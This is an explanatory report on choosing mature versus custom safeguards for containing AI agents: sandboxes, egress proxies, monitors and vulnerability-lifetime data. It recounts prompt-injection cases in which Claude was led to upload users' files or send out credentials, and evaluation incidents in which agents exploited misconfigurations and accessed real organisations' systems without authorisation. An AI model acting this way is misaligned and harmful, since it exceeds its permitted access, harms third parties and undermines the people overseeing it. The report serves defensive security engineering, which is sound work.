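# Mature general-purpose components or custom-built safeguards for AI safety: how to choose

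## The choice between reusing and building a safeguard

Safety tooling is the software an AI laboratory uses to limit what its models can reach, monitor what they do and test them before release. It matters most for agents, which are models that run programs, edit files and use the internet on someone's behalf, often for long periods unsupervised. A laboratory can use general-purpose software that thousands of other organisations already run, or write its own. The choice affects how many weaknesses remain that an outside attacker, or the model itself, could exploit.

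### What the tooling consists of

An isolation boundary limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Engineers can build one with virtual machines, containers or system-call filters. A virtual machine is an entire computer simulated in software, with its own operating system. A hypervisor runs virtual machines on the physical hardware and keeps them apart. A container packs a program together with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the system, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine. Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file, and a system-call filter refuses the calls that a given program doesn't need. People often call any environment made of these parts a "sandbox", but Linux developers use the word more strictly. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp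 BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that a filter on its own "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build them.

Egress control is a rule, together with the software that enforces it, about what data may leave an isolated environment and where it may go. It often takes the form of a proxy, a program that sits between two others and forwards or blocks the messages between them. Credential handling determines where passwords and access keys are stored and which of them an agent receives. A key that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it. Logs record what happened so that people can read about it later.

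Two further parts, monitors and test harnesses, check behaviour. A monitor is a classifier or language model that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks some of them. A test harness runs a model or safeguard through prepared tasks and attacks, then scores the results.

### Between the two ends of the scale

A mature component is general-purpose software that many parties have used, attacked and repaired for years, such as a hypervisor or a system-call filter. A custom safeguard is code or a model that a laboratory builds for its own safety purpose and that few outsiders have tested. Most safeguards fall between the two.

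A standard tool that a laboratory has configured for itself is close to the mature end, but the configuration is new work. A system-call filter's code may be many years old, for example, while its list of permitted calls is a week old. The developers of gVisor, an open-source sandbox, point out that such a filter provides little protection until someone has narrowed it to exactly the calls that one workload needs, and that a generic setting, loose enough for every program, leaves most of the kernel exposed.

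A thin layer of the laboratory's own code on top of a standard tool is closer to the custom end. For example, a laboratory might use an ordinary proxy to carry the traffic and add a few hundred new lines of code to decide which requests may pass. The proxy's long record of use does not protect against errors in those lines.

A custom-built component can also become a mature one. gVisor places a second kernel between the sandboxed program and the host kernel, and its developers built that second kernel by writing their own version of Linux's system-call interface from scratch. That code was not mature when it first ran. By May 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers counted gVisor among the components that developers had been hardening against well-resourced adversaries since long before AI agents existed.

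### The case for reuse

The strongest argument for reuse is that attackers and defenders have together removed more flaws from widely attacked software than any laboratory could remove from its own. Anthropic's engineers summarized this argument when they wrote that hypervisors, system-call filters and container runtimes "have survived more adversarial attention than anything you'll build".

Large programs ship with some vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. Ordinary testing misses them because a program with a vulnerability does its job as well as one without. Finding them takes skilled people, and the search is slow and too expensive for any single company to pay for enough of it. Thousands of outsiders, some hostile and some friendly, search a widely used component for vulnerabilities, and each repair protects every user who installs it, whereas a laboratory's own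 code is examined only by the laboratory's reviewers. Better engineers narrow this gap only a little, because the code still lacks outsiders' attempts to break it. Measurements of old code give this reasoning some support, since vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand or per million lines, tends to fall as code ages.

Nearly all of this comes from cryptography, where "don't roll your own crypto" has been standard advice for decades. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) argued in *Crypto-Gram* that a sensible designer reuses components the field already trusts and invents new ones only where absolutely necessary. He compared IPSec and PPTP, two ways of securing a private connection over the internet. A committee designed IPSec in the open from 1992 onwards, with outsiders proposing mechanisms, breaking them and fixing them. Microsoft built PPTP in-house, with its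 own methods for checking identities and generating keys, and shipped it in Windows. In 1998 Schneier's firm published an analysis that found serious flaws in all the home-made parts. Microsoft had not known about these flaws because nobody outside the company had examined the design.

Schneier also argued that anyone "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break", and that people then mistake their own failure to break it for strength. *Schneier's Law*, his later note on the saying, traces the idea back at least to Charles Babbage, who remarked in 1864 on how firmly amateurs believe in their own ciphers. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) describes a more recent case, a standard for electricity networks whose designers used a home-made routine for authenticating messages. Analysts recovered its secret key with 13 queries and almost no computation.

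Anecdotes like these tend to be about disasters, so measurements are better evidence. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) covers 312 recorded vulnerabilities from eight cryptographic libraries. Only 27.2% were cryptographic mistakes, while 37.2% were memory-safety errors, which are mistakes in managing the computer's memory that any C program can contain. If most vulnerabilities in cryptographic code come from ordinary programming errors, the advice against building your own should also apply to proxies and sandboxes.

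Despite its title, though, the study covers no home-made cryptography. All eight libraries are established projects, most of them very widely used. The warning to amateurs is an inference from how badly the specialists do. In the libraries with good enough records, the median vulnerability stayed open to attack for 4.18 years, from the release of the first affected version to the release of the fix. A newcomer would probably do worse, but the figure is also a reason to be less impressed by the specialists.

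Blessing and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lazar and colleagues, which found that only 17% of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities originated in the libraries' own code. Most came from programmers misusing the libraries. Part of that gap may reflect how many more programs call a library than there are libraries. Even so, a laboratory that reuses a good component should expect its mistakes to occur where its own code and settings interact with that component.

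### The case for building

Mature components are large, so they can contain many flaws even when they have few per line of code. Blessing and colleagues estimate that developers introduced at least one vulnerability for every thousand lines they added to OpenSSL, the most widely used of the eight libraries. If that rate held everywhere, a custom proxy of 500 lines would start with about half a vulnerability on average. A general-purpose component of 500,000 lines would have started with about 500, and its users would need to find and fix 99.9% of them to match the proxy. This comparison is rough because the rate comes from one library and covers only flaws that somebody found, and because a program inside a sandbox can reach only some of the large component's code. Still, a small custom program starts with an advantage when the job is small enough for one, which rules out safeguards such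 as hypervisors that can't be written in 500 lines.

Reuse also exposes the laboratory to supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they obtain from someone else. A standard component depends on other libraries, and both receive updates from maintainers the laboratory has never met. Code that the laboratory writes itself, with no outside dependencies, avoids this kind of attack.

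Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, argued that the attention reused software receives also helps attackers. They examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages and recorded when the first few vulnerabilities in each became public. If software improved with age, the easy flaws should surface soon after release and the rest ever more slowly. But in 62% of releases, the wait for the first vulnerability was longer than the wait between the first and the second. Clark and colleagues call this initial quiet period the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days. They also found that 77% of the first vulnerabilities affected earlier versions too, so those flaws had gone unnoticed through at least one previous release. They argue that attackers need time to learn a system and that reused code gives them a head start, which is why they call attacker familiarity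 "a contraindication for software reuse".

That conclusion goes further than the data support. Most of the code in a new release is old, so we should expect most of the first flaws discovered to be old too. A honeymoon is only the time before someone publishes a flaw, and the flaw is present throughout. A few quiet months may be worth having for mass-market software with no particular enemies, but an attacker who wants one laboratory's models will study that laboratory's code, however obscure it is.

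Even heavily attacked software can keep serious flaws for years. The Linux kernel is among the most widely attacked software, yet in April 2026 the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) alerted administrators to a vulnerability that had entered the kernel in 2017 and affected most versions of Linux. A researcher had found it with the help of AI analysis. Machines that host containers were among the priorities for patching, since containers rely on the shared kernel to keep them apart. Makers of standard sandboxes do not promise perfect security. gVisor's developers (2019), for example, assumed that an attacker with enough time and resources could break any security boundary.

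Even if mature components had no flaws left, another objection would remain, which is that their designers had other problems in mind. gVisor's developers state that an attacker who takes over the program inside the sandbox keeps access to whatever the sandbox's configuration allows. With an AI agent, that access is the usual worry. An agent may read a document containing hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and send its user's files to an address that the rules permit, all without breaching the isolation boundary. People still disagree about how much isolation can do against a misbehaving agent. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) presents himself mostly as a referee between other people's positions.

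The arguments for reusing and for building a safeguard conflict less often than it seems. The argument for reuse applies when a mature program and a custom one would do the same job, and Schneier limited his advice to situations where "viable, long-studied alternatives exist". Hypervisors don't judge whether an agent's next command serves its user, so they aren't an alternative to a custom safeguard for that job. Where a mature program for the job does exist, the dispute is over whether outsiders have removed enough of its flaws to make up for its size and dependencies.

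### Age, users and exposure

The case for reusing a mature component depends on its adversarial exposure, which is the amount and quality of attack it has faced, in use or in tests. This exposure is what reveals vulnerabilities. People who defend a component as mature tend to cite its age or how many organisations run it instead, but age is only the time since release, and the number of users shows how much depends on the software.

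Popular, old programs have often faced more attacks, because popularity increases the reward for attackers and age gives them more time. But a program can be widely used for years without anyone testing its security. Users report crashes and missing features but seldom find vulnerabilities, because nothing visible goes wrong until someone exploits one. Years can also pass before anyone attempts an attack. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier observes that a weak design that passes a brief first review usually never receives a second. Such a design can then remain in use for years with no reported vulnerabilities.

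TETRA is a European radio standard that police forces, emergency services and utilities use around the world, and its encryption runs in millions of devices. For more than two decades the standards body kept the ciphers secret and released them only to approved parties under non-disclosure agreements. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) extracted the ciphers from a commercially available radio and published the first public in-depth analysis of the system, *All cops are broadcasting*. They found five serious vulnerabilities, two of them critical. One of the most severe could be found without the secret ciphers, and they suspect that the secrecy around the system had discouraged researchers from looking.

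Hostile governments may well have been attacking TETRA all along, and Meijer and colleagues think it likely that such adversaries had the specifications. Such attacks do not remove flaws, because the attackers have every reason to keep their findings secret. A component's past exposure to attack is a reason to reuse it only when the findings reach someone who repairs the software and the repair reaches the people who run it.

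People often judge a component's exposure to attack by its age and number of users, probably because these are easy to look up. To assess exposure directly, a laboratory has to find out who attacked the component, with what access and for how long, what they found, and whether the fixes shipped. This information can be hard to get for sandboxes. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, complained that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard for him to know how much he can trust them.

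## Splitting a safeguard into functions and checking which parts have failed

The safeguards around an agent do several jobs, and a laboratory may do well to reuse a component for one job and build its own for another. Its engineers therefore start by listing the jobs, then note which mature components could do each one and what they would still have to write themselves.

### The functions and their candidates

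Most of the candidates in the table below appear in Anthropic's guide to deploying agents securely. For isolation, the guide covers gVisor and Firecracker, a stripped-down program that starts small virtual machines in under 125 milliseconds. Bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS are lighter tools that restrict what a single program can access. Kata Containers puts each container inside a small virtual machine. Envoy, Squid and mitmproxy are general-purpose proxies. Kubernetes is the usual system for running containers across many machines, and Cilium enforces network rules between those containers.

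| Function | Mature candidates | What the laboratory still has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating the code an agent runs | gVisor, Firecracker, Kata Containers, desktop hypervisors, bubblewrap, Seatbelt | The choice of boundary for each task; code that starts and stops sandboxes |
| Limiting file access | Read-only folders, temporary in-memory folders, overlay filesystems that hold changes in a separate layer | The list of folders an agent may read or change; checks on the paths it requests |
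| Egress control | Envoy, Squid, mitmproxy, Cilium, cloud firewalls | The list of destinations; rules on what a request may do there, and under whose account |
| Credential handling | The operating system's keychain, Envoy's credential injector | Rules on which task gets which access; short-lived tokens with narrow rights |
| Logging | Proxy logs, standard log exports | The choice of what to record and who receives an alert |
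| Checking the configuration | Kubernetes admission policies | The conditions to enforce; a test before each run that the sandbox is closed |
| Asking for the user's consent | None for an agent's own settings and commands | The prompt; the rule on what may happen before the user answers |
| Judging an agent's actions | None | The monitor, its instructions and its threshold for blocking |
| Running evaluations | Inspect, an open-source framework that several evaluators share | The tasks, the scoring and the limits stated to the model |

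Most entries in the last column are rules about what one particular agent may do, so no outside developer could have written them in advance. Customers who buy a managed product still have to do some of this work. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documents a version of gVisor that Google runs for its customers. Google tells some of them to add a network rule so that a malicious program can't read details of the project and machine it runs on. It also warns that gVisor does not protect against every vulnerability in NVIDIA's drivers, which matters to anyone who gives a sandboxed program access to a graphics processor.

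Standard software can do part of the checking. Kubernetes can apply a rule, called an admission policy, to each new workload before starting it. Its *Agent Sandbox* shows a policy that rejects any sandbox configured without gVisor. An engineer still has to know to check for gVisor.

One program often performs several of these functions. Anthropic's guide recommends a proxy outside the sandbox that adds credentials to an agent's outgoing requests, so the agent never sees the credentials. The same proxy can enforce the list of allowed destinations and log the traffic. This keeps the credentials in one place, but a single mistake in the proxy could undermine three of the functions in the table.

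### Three architectures at Anthropic

After separating the functions, we need to find out which have failed in practice. Anthropic's May 2026 account covers three products, each with a different isolation boundary.

In the chat service Claude.ai, Claude writes code and runs it in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. Nothing runs on the user's computer, so the boundary has to protect Anthropic's infrastructure and isolate customers from each other. The engineers trusted gVisor and the system-call filter, and focused their review on the newer parts around them, such as the network configuration and the code that manages the containers.

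Claude Code is a programming agent that runs on a developer's own computer, with access to files and the command line. In the first version, Claude could read freely but had to ask the user before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved roughly 93% of these requests and became less attentive as they saw more of them. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, in which Claude can write to the project folder and has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. A privileged process outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply the sandbox to each command, so the boundary depends partly on that process and on the user's judgement. Anthropic has since used a classifier for some approvals, which misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

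Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not expect them to judge commands. It uses a full virtual machine, run by the hypervisor that Apple or Microsoft supplies with the operating system. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user has chosen and a settings folder, while credentials stay outside it, in the keychain. In the first version, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside had the authority to grant it an exception.

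Anthropic later relaxed that strict design because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the whole product unusable. It moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine and kept the code the agent runs inside. It also moved out the local programs that connect Claude to other software, partly because they were hard to audit inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the reduction in security from moving the loop minimal, since the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach. But the hypervisor now encloses less of the product, and its good record isn't evidence about the security of the parts outside it.

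### What failed

Anthropic reports no failure of gVisor, the system-call filters or the hypervisors in any of the three products. The problems arose in the layers around these components.

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which had the same cause. When a developer opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. In all three cases, Anthropic's own start-up code processed material from the folder before the developer answered. The fix was to delay reading the project's settings until the developer had agreed.

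In February 2026, to test whether colleagues could be tricked, a researcher at Anthropic persuaded an employee to run a prompt that looked like ordinary work but also told Claude to send out credentials. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic's model-level defences look for departures from what the user wants, but here the instruction came from the user. The engineers concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

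The failure that Anthropic calls its most consequential involved Cowork's egress control. A custom proxy compared each request's destination with a list of approved domains. Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude, had to be on the list because Cowork cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents through that API to someone else's Anthropic account. The virtual machine worked as designed throughout, but the proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

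The hypervisor's effective isolation caused another problem. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity, and that software could not monitor what happened inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Because of this record, Anthropic's engineers advised readers to "be wary of custom components". They wrote that the standard parts had held up and that the flaws were in what they had built themselves around those parts.

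### How far the record supports that advice

A handful of incidents at one company is a small sample, and this one is biased towards flaws in the newer code. The engineers concentrated their review on that code, and someone who discovers a flaw in Apple's hypervisor would normally report it to Apple, not Anthropic. An attacker who can send data out through a permitted route also has little reason to devote months to attacking the hypervisor, so the absence of known hypervisor failures may partly reflect a lack of serious attempts.

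Later evidence from the same company is somewhat better, because it includes cybersecurity tests, in which models probe their surroundings persistently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a search through transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Among the runs inside Anthropic's sandbox tooling, the search found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic still moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and set pre-release models to attack the virtualization software.

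Mature parts do fail, however. OpenAI (2026) reported that in its July 2026 evaluation incident, the isolation failed at standard third-party software with a previously unknown flaw, not at custom code.

The approved-domain incident is also weaker evidence against custom code than it first appears, because Squid, a decades-old proxy, would have passed the same traffic if Anthropic had given it the same list of destinations. Anthropic's deployment guide, which recommends several standard proxies, warns that an agent can send data to any domain on the list. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs its tests on a platform that uses Cilium, gVisor and Kata. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* warns that, apart from a special rule for GitHub, the network settings of the platform's Kata sandboxes do not stop an agent from sending data to an allowed host.

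A laboratory uses its own code to define what its agents may do, so mistakes about what to allow will appear in that code, however good the programmers are. If the laboratory moved the list of domains into a standard proxy's configuration file, the mistake would move with it. A count of failures by component will therefore over-represent custom parts, even if their code is no worse.

Anthropic's repair was more custom work. It added a proxy inside the virtual machine that reads requests to Anthropic's API and allows only those carrying that machine's session token, which blocks requests made with anyone else's key. An off-the-shelf proxy could have handled the decryption and forwarding, but Anthropic would still have had to write the rule for which requests to allow. The engineers put the proxy inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from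 any other customer's.

The new proxy started with no more outside testing than the old one. It also runs on the agent's side of the hypervisor, so code that gained full control of the virtual machine could probably interfere with it. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork and expects only the two outside the virtual machine's kernel to survive such a takeover. The repair closed a real gap, but it doesn't seem to show that mature components are better.

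### Coding defects and specification errors

A program has a coding defect when it doesn't do what its author intended. It has a specification error when it does what its author intended but the intended behavior permits harm. Engineers can tell which one caused an incident by asking whether a flawless implementation of the intended rule would have prevented it. If so, the cause was a coding defect, and otherwise it was a specification error.

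By this test, the approved-domain incident was a specification error, since a perfect destination filter would still have let the files go to the same place. The failure in the phishing exercise was also a specification error, because no program malfunctioned and the rules in force allowed Claude both to read the credentials and to contact an outside address.

The start-up failures in Claude Code look more like coding defects. Anthropic meant the trust prompt to come first, and a program that always put it first would have been safe. This classification is less certain, though, because the same mistake turned up in three places, which suggests that nobody had specified what start-up code was allowed to read. Real incidents often involve both kinds of failure, and the test is most useful for deciding what to repair.

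Maturity removes coding defects well. Claude Code's start-up code has begun to mature in this way, since outsiders found flaws and Anthropic repaired them. Specification errors mostly remain, because the rule is specific to one laboratory. Ten thousand other organisations can run the same proxy for years without testing whether that laboratory's agent should be able to upload files to a particular address.

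Specifications can also mature when people share them, as the design of IPSec did. Anthropic's engineers now treat approving a domain as granting permission to use every function it offers, and another laboratory can adopt that principle without reusing any of their software. METR's egress proxy applies a stricter version. For most allowed hosts, it accepts only request types meant for reading, with almost no content attached. On GitHub and two similar sites, it also lets an agent copy a code repository but not upload changes. Users can write finer rules by host, request type and path. METR acknowledges that limiting the type of request does not limit everything a request can carry.

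Configuration mistakes don't fit neatly into either category. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model reached the internet from or through a partner's test environment and then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither company knew about had left that access open.

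The intended rule was right, and the models did not need to exploit a flaw in the isolation software to get out. As with a coding defect, implementing the rule correctly would have prevented the incidents. But wider use of the same software would not have revealed the mistake, which was in one partner's set-up. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who test pre-release models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

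### The UK institute's toolkit

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to make similar choices for its evaluations. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes the software it released in August 2025, after finding existing sandboxes too limited. Some could run Python code securely, for example, but gave the agent no access to the internet or a filesystem. Evaluators need agents to work with many kinds of system, and they can't always predict which tools a model will use.

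AISI concluded that it had to build something, so it wrote three plugins that connect standard isolation boundaries to Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, rather than building a boundary of its own. The plugins use Docker Compose for small groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox for virtual machines in high-risk tests. AISI also developed a protocol that helps evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs.

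Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends in the commands that the model requests. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in Cowork when it moved the control loop out of the virtual machine. The drawback is that a trusted program has to handle whatever comes back from the sandbox. AISI acknowledged that agents might one day use this route to attack Inspect's own code, and said it was considering defences. In such an attack, the weak point would again be custom software next to a mature boundary.

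AISI's protocol rates isolation separately for tooling (which tools the model can use), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on) and network (which outside systems the model can contact). An incident in July 2026 showed why a single rating would mislead. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. None broke out or tried to break out of the virtual machines, so the incident provides little evidence about how strong those were.

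The agents didn't need to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access to download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This was a specification error that a better hypervisor would not have prevented. A rule can become wrong in this way even when the software and its settings stay the same.

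Some of Inspect's defaults protect users from their own mistakes. AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the framework's current documentation, explains that the Docker configuration Inspect generates gives containers no network access. Inspect also blocks Docker sandboxes from writing to folders on the host unless the user explicitly allows it. But a custom configuration replaces the generated one entirely, and Docker Compose allows outbound internet access by default. The mature component, Docker Compose, therefore has the more permissive default, and Inspect's custom layer is safer until a user overrides it. Users must also install security updates for Docker and the software beneath it themselves, since Inspect checks only that Docker is recent enough to support the features Inspect needs.

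Inspect is moving towards the mature end of the scale. By June 2026, two years after releasing it, AISI counted more than 240 contributors. Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, had dropped its internal framework for Inspect after a three-month trial, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", including secure sandboxes. But this evidence shows how much Inspect has been used, not how much it has been attacked.

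Each new user also adds its own settings and code. AISI designed the Kubernetes plugin around its own infrastructure, and AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* says that other organisations may have to adapt it. METR built its platform on Inspect and offers gVisor, but at the platform's standard isolation level, a task's containers can run directly on the shared kernel unless the task's author or the operator has chosen stronger isolation. METR tells its users not to assume that gVisor is in use without checking.

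## Estimating remaining flaws from the age of the code

Coding flaws disappear only slowly as a component matures, so a laboratory choosing a component needs to know roughly how many are left. Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, but for those that developers have already fixed, they can work out how long each had been in the code. If flaws disappear at a steady rate, the age of a piece of code gives an estimate of how many it still contains.

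### How long vulnerabilities last

*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) studied 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including the Linux kernel, the Firefox and Chromium browsers and OpenSSL. It measured each vulnerability's lifetime, the time between the code change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. It matched 5,914 of the projects' 11,959 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to a fix.

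The date of the original mistake is harder to find than the date of its fix. Most projects keep their code in git, which records the date and author of every change, or "commit". The command "git blame" shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Li and Paxson ran it on the lines that a fix altered and took the most recent date as the latest likely date of the mistake. Alexopoulos and colleagues later checked this approach against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins developers and researchers had already traced, and found that it underestimated their lifetimes by 347 days on average.

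Their own method also examines the lines around any code that a fix adds, which helps when the mistake was a missing check and the fix deletes nothing. It then averages the dates of all the commits it finds, giving more weight to those that account for more lines:

d = (b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ)

Here dᵢ is the date of a commit and bᵢ is the number of times git blame pointed to it. If three lines trace back to a commit on day 100 and one line to a commit on day 500, the estimated date is day 200.

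On the 1,171 known cases, this overestimated lifetimes by 117 days on average. The errors had a standard deviation of 933 days, so the estimate for any single vulnerability is close to useless. Averages are much more accurate because the errors mostly cancel out. The researchers put the margin of error at 395 days either way for a group of 20 vulnerabilities and 176 days for a group of 100. They used the traced dates where they had them and estimates elsewhere. The method works only on C and C++ files, so 5,436 of the 5,914 vulnerabilities received a lifetime.

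The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which every remaining flaw has the same chance of being fixed each day, however long it has lasted. With this mean, developers fix about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, and half are fixed after 1,041 days. The curve fits well up to about 5,000 days, which covers 98% of the data.

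The projects varied widely, from a mean of 758 days in Chromium to 3,169 days in Tcpdump, a tool for recording network traffic. Other measurements fall within or near this range. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports averages from 847 to 1,473 days across several package ecosystems, measured between releases. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a median of at least 2.6 years for the OpenBSD operating system. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, traces the origin of every curl vulnerability by hand. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024), he reported a median of 2,583 days across 161 vulnerabilities.

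A constant rate of decay also requires the remaining flaws to be no harder to find than those already fixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found some support for this. Within Linux, Chromium and Firefox, lifetimes did not differ significantly between types of vulnerability, and the researchers concluded that developers find vulnerabilities in roughly random order. But Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, studied 125,183 Linux bugs of all kinds and found that lifetimes differed widely between types. Race conditions, mistakes that appear only when events happen in a particular order, lasted 5.1 years on average, while mistakes involving empty memory references lasted 2.2. Qu sorted the bugs by keyword, and most were not known security flaws, but timing mistakes are probably still harder to find than the rest.

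The researchers also expected fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs until it crashes, to shorten lifetimes. Developers began using modern fuzzers widely around 2016. Lifetimes should have risen for a while as the fuzzers found old flaws, then dropped. Neither change appeared in Linux, where the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities followed the same trend as those of other vulnerabilities up to 2020. The kernel's USB code may help explain why. Fuzzing found one batch of vulnerabilities there in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzer then found more in versions already fuzzed extensively.

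### Why lifetimes are rising

The average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year rose by about 43 days per year. The increase was clear in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server. Four other projects also had an increase, though there was less data to support it, and the remaining four, including Firefox, had no particular trend.

This could be good news, because if developers fix flaws faster than they introduce them, new flaws become scarce and the ones they find are increasingly old. A kernel developer gave the journalist Jonathan Corbet this explanation in 2010, when new analysis tools were uncovering very old flaws in Linux. On a more pessimistic reading, developers introduce flaws at least as fast as they fix them, and the flaws they find are getting older because the code is getting older.

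Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the pessimistic reading more likely. If new flaws were becoming scarce, short lifetimes should have become rarer relative to long ones, changing the distribution's shape. Instead, the distribution stayed exponential and stretched towards longer lifetimes. This is indirect evidence that these projects are not running out of vulnerabilities, since nobody counted how many flaws developers introduced each year.

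The researchers then used git blame to date every line of code in four projects as it stood on 1 July each year. Vulnerability lifetimes closely tracked the average age of the code but were consistently shorter, and in Chromium the gap widened over time. The researchers took the widening gap as a sign that some old code had matured and no longer yielded vulnerabilities. They acknowledged that people might not be searching that code, but doubted that vulnerability hunters treat old code very differently from even older code.

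### From lifetimes to density

A lifetime can be converted into a vulnerability density. Suppose developers introduce D₀ flaws per thousand lines and the mean lifetime is m. Under an exponential distribution, a fraction e^(−t/m) of those flaws remains after time t, so code of age t has a density of

D(t) = D₀ · e^(−t/m)

New code has e^(t/m) times the flaw density of old code. When t is five years (1,826 days) and m is the study's mean of 1,501 days, the ratio is e^1.22, or 3.4. With a mean of 2.5 years, it is e^2, or 7.4.

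Google published both ratios on its security blog in 2024, using the study's lifetimes for the first and lifetimes from Android and Chromium for the second. Google argued that since old code loses its flaws anyway, developers can leave most of it alone and write new code in languages that prevent memory errors, as Android has done with Rust. In Google's simulation, the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities eventually fell even though the amount of code in unsafe languages was still growing.

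Google overstated the study's findings when it took them to show that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. The median lifetime in the study was 1,078 days, so half of the vulnerabilities had been in the code for about three years or more when developers fixed them.

Google was also comparing old and new code within its own projects, where similar engineers write and test both. A laboratory comparing Linux with its own proxy can't assume that both started with the same density of flaws. The lifetimes also come from projects that many outsiders search for flaws, so the laboratory can't assume a 3.4-fold reduction for a custom program that has run unexamined for five years.

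The ratio also depends heavily on the project. The table below applies the formula to each project's mean.

| Project | Use | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) | Density of new code relative to five-year-old code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 758 | 585 | 11.1 |
| FFmpeg | Audio and video processing | 1,092 | 846 | 5.3 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 1,339 | 1,082 | 3.9 |
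| Linux | Operating-system kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 | 2.9 |
| QEMU | Hardware emulation for virtual machines | 1,744 | 1,554 | 2.8 |
| Wireshark | Network analysis | 1,834 | 1,475 | 2.7 |
| Apache httpd | Web server | 1,900 | 1,576 | 2.6 |
| Postgres | Database | 2,337 | 2,140 | 2.2 |
| OpenSSL | Cryptography | 2,602 | 2,509 | 2.0 |
| PHP | Programming language | 2,872 | 2,676 | 1.9 |
| Tcpdump | Network recording | 3,169 | 3,236 | 1.8 |
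| All vulnerabilities together | | 1,501 | 1,078 | 3.4 |

Linux, Firefox and Chromium account for 77% of the 5,914 vulnerabilities, so they dominate the overall mean. If every project is weighted equally, the mean is 1,943 days and the ratio falls to 2.6. For an isolation boundary, the ratios for Linux and QEMU are probably the most relevant, and both are below 3.

The exponential curve fits single projects less well than it fits all the data together. In an exponential distribution, the median is 69% of the mean. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe most projects as close to this, but in their results the median ranges from 77% of the mean for Chromium to 102% for Tcpdump. For PHP, the formula predicts that half of the flaws will be gone after 5.5 years, but it took 7.3. The dating method may cause some of the discrepancy, since averaging several dates makes very short and very long lifetimes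 rarer. If it doesn't explain all of it, the formula underestimates how many flaws remain in five-year-old code in the slower projects.

### Weighing size against age

We can estimate the number of flaws in a component by multiplying its flaw density by its size. For the starting density, we can use Android's historical figure for C and C++, which *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) puts at close to 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. That is about one per thousand lines, similar to Blessing and colleagues' minimum estimate for OpenSSL.

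Suppose a laboratory can either reuse a component with 100,000 lines of five-year-old code that an attacker could reach, or write 3,000 new lines that do the same job. At about one flaw per 1,000 new lines, the old code started with about 100 flaws, and dividing by 3.4 for its age leaves about 29. The new code has about 3. The old code has far fewer flaws per line, but more in total because it is 33 times larger.

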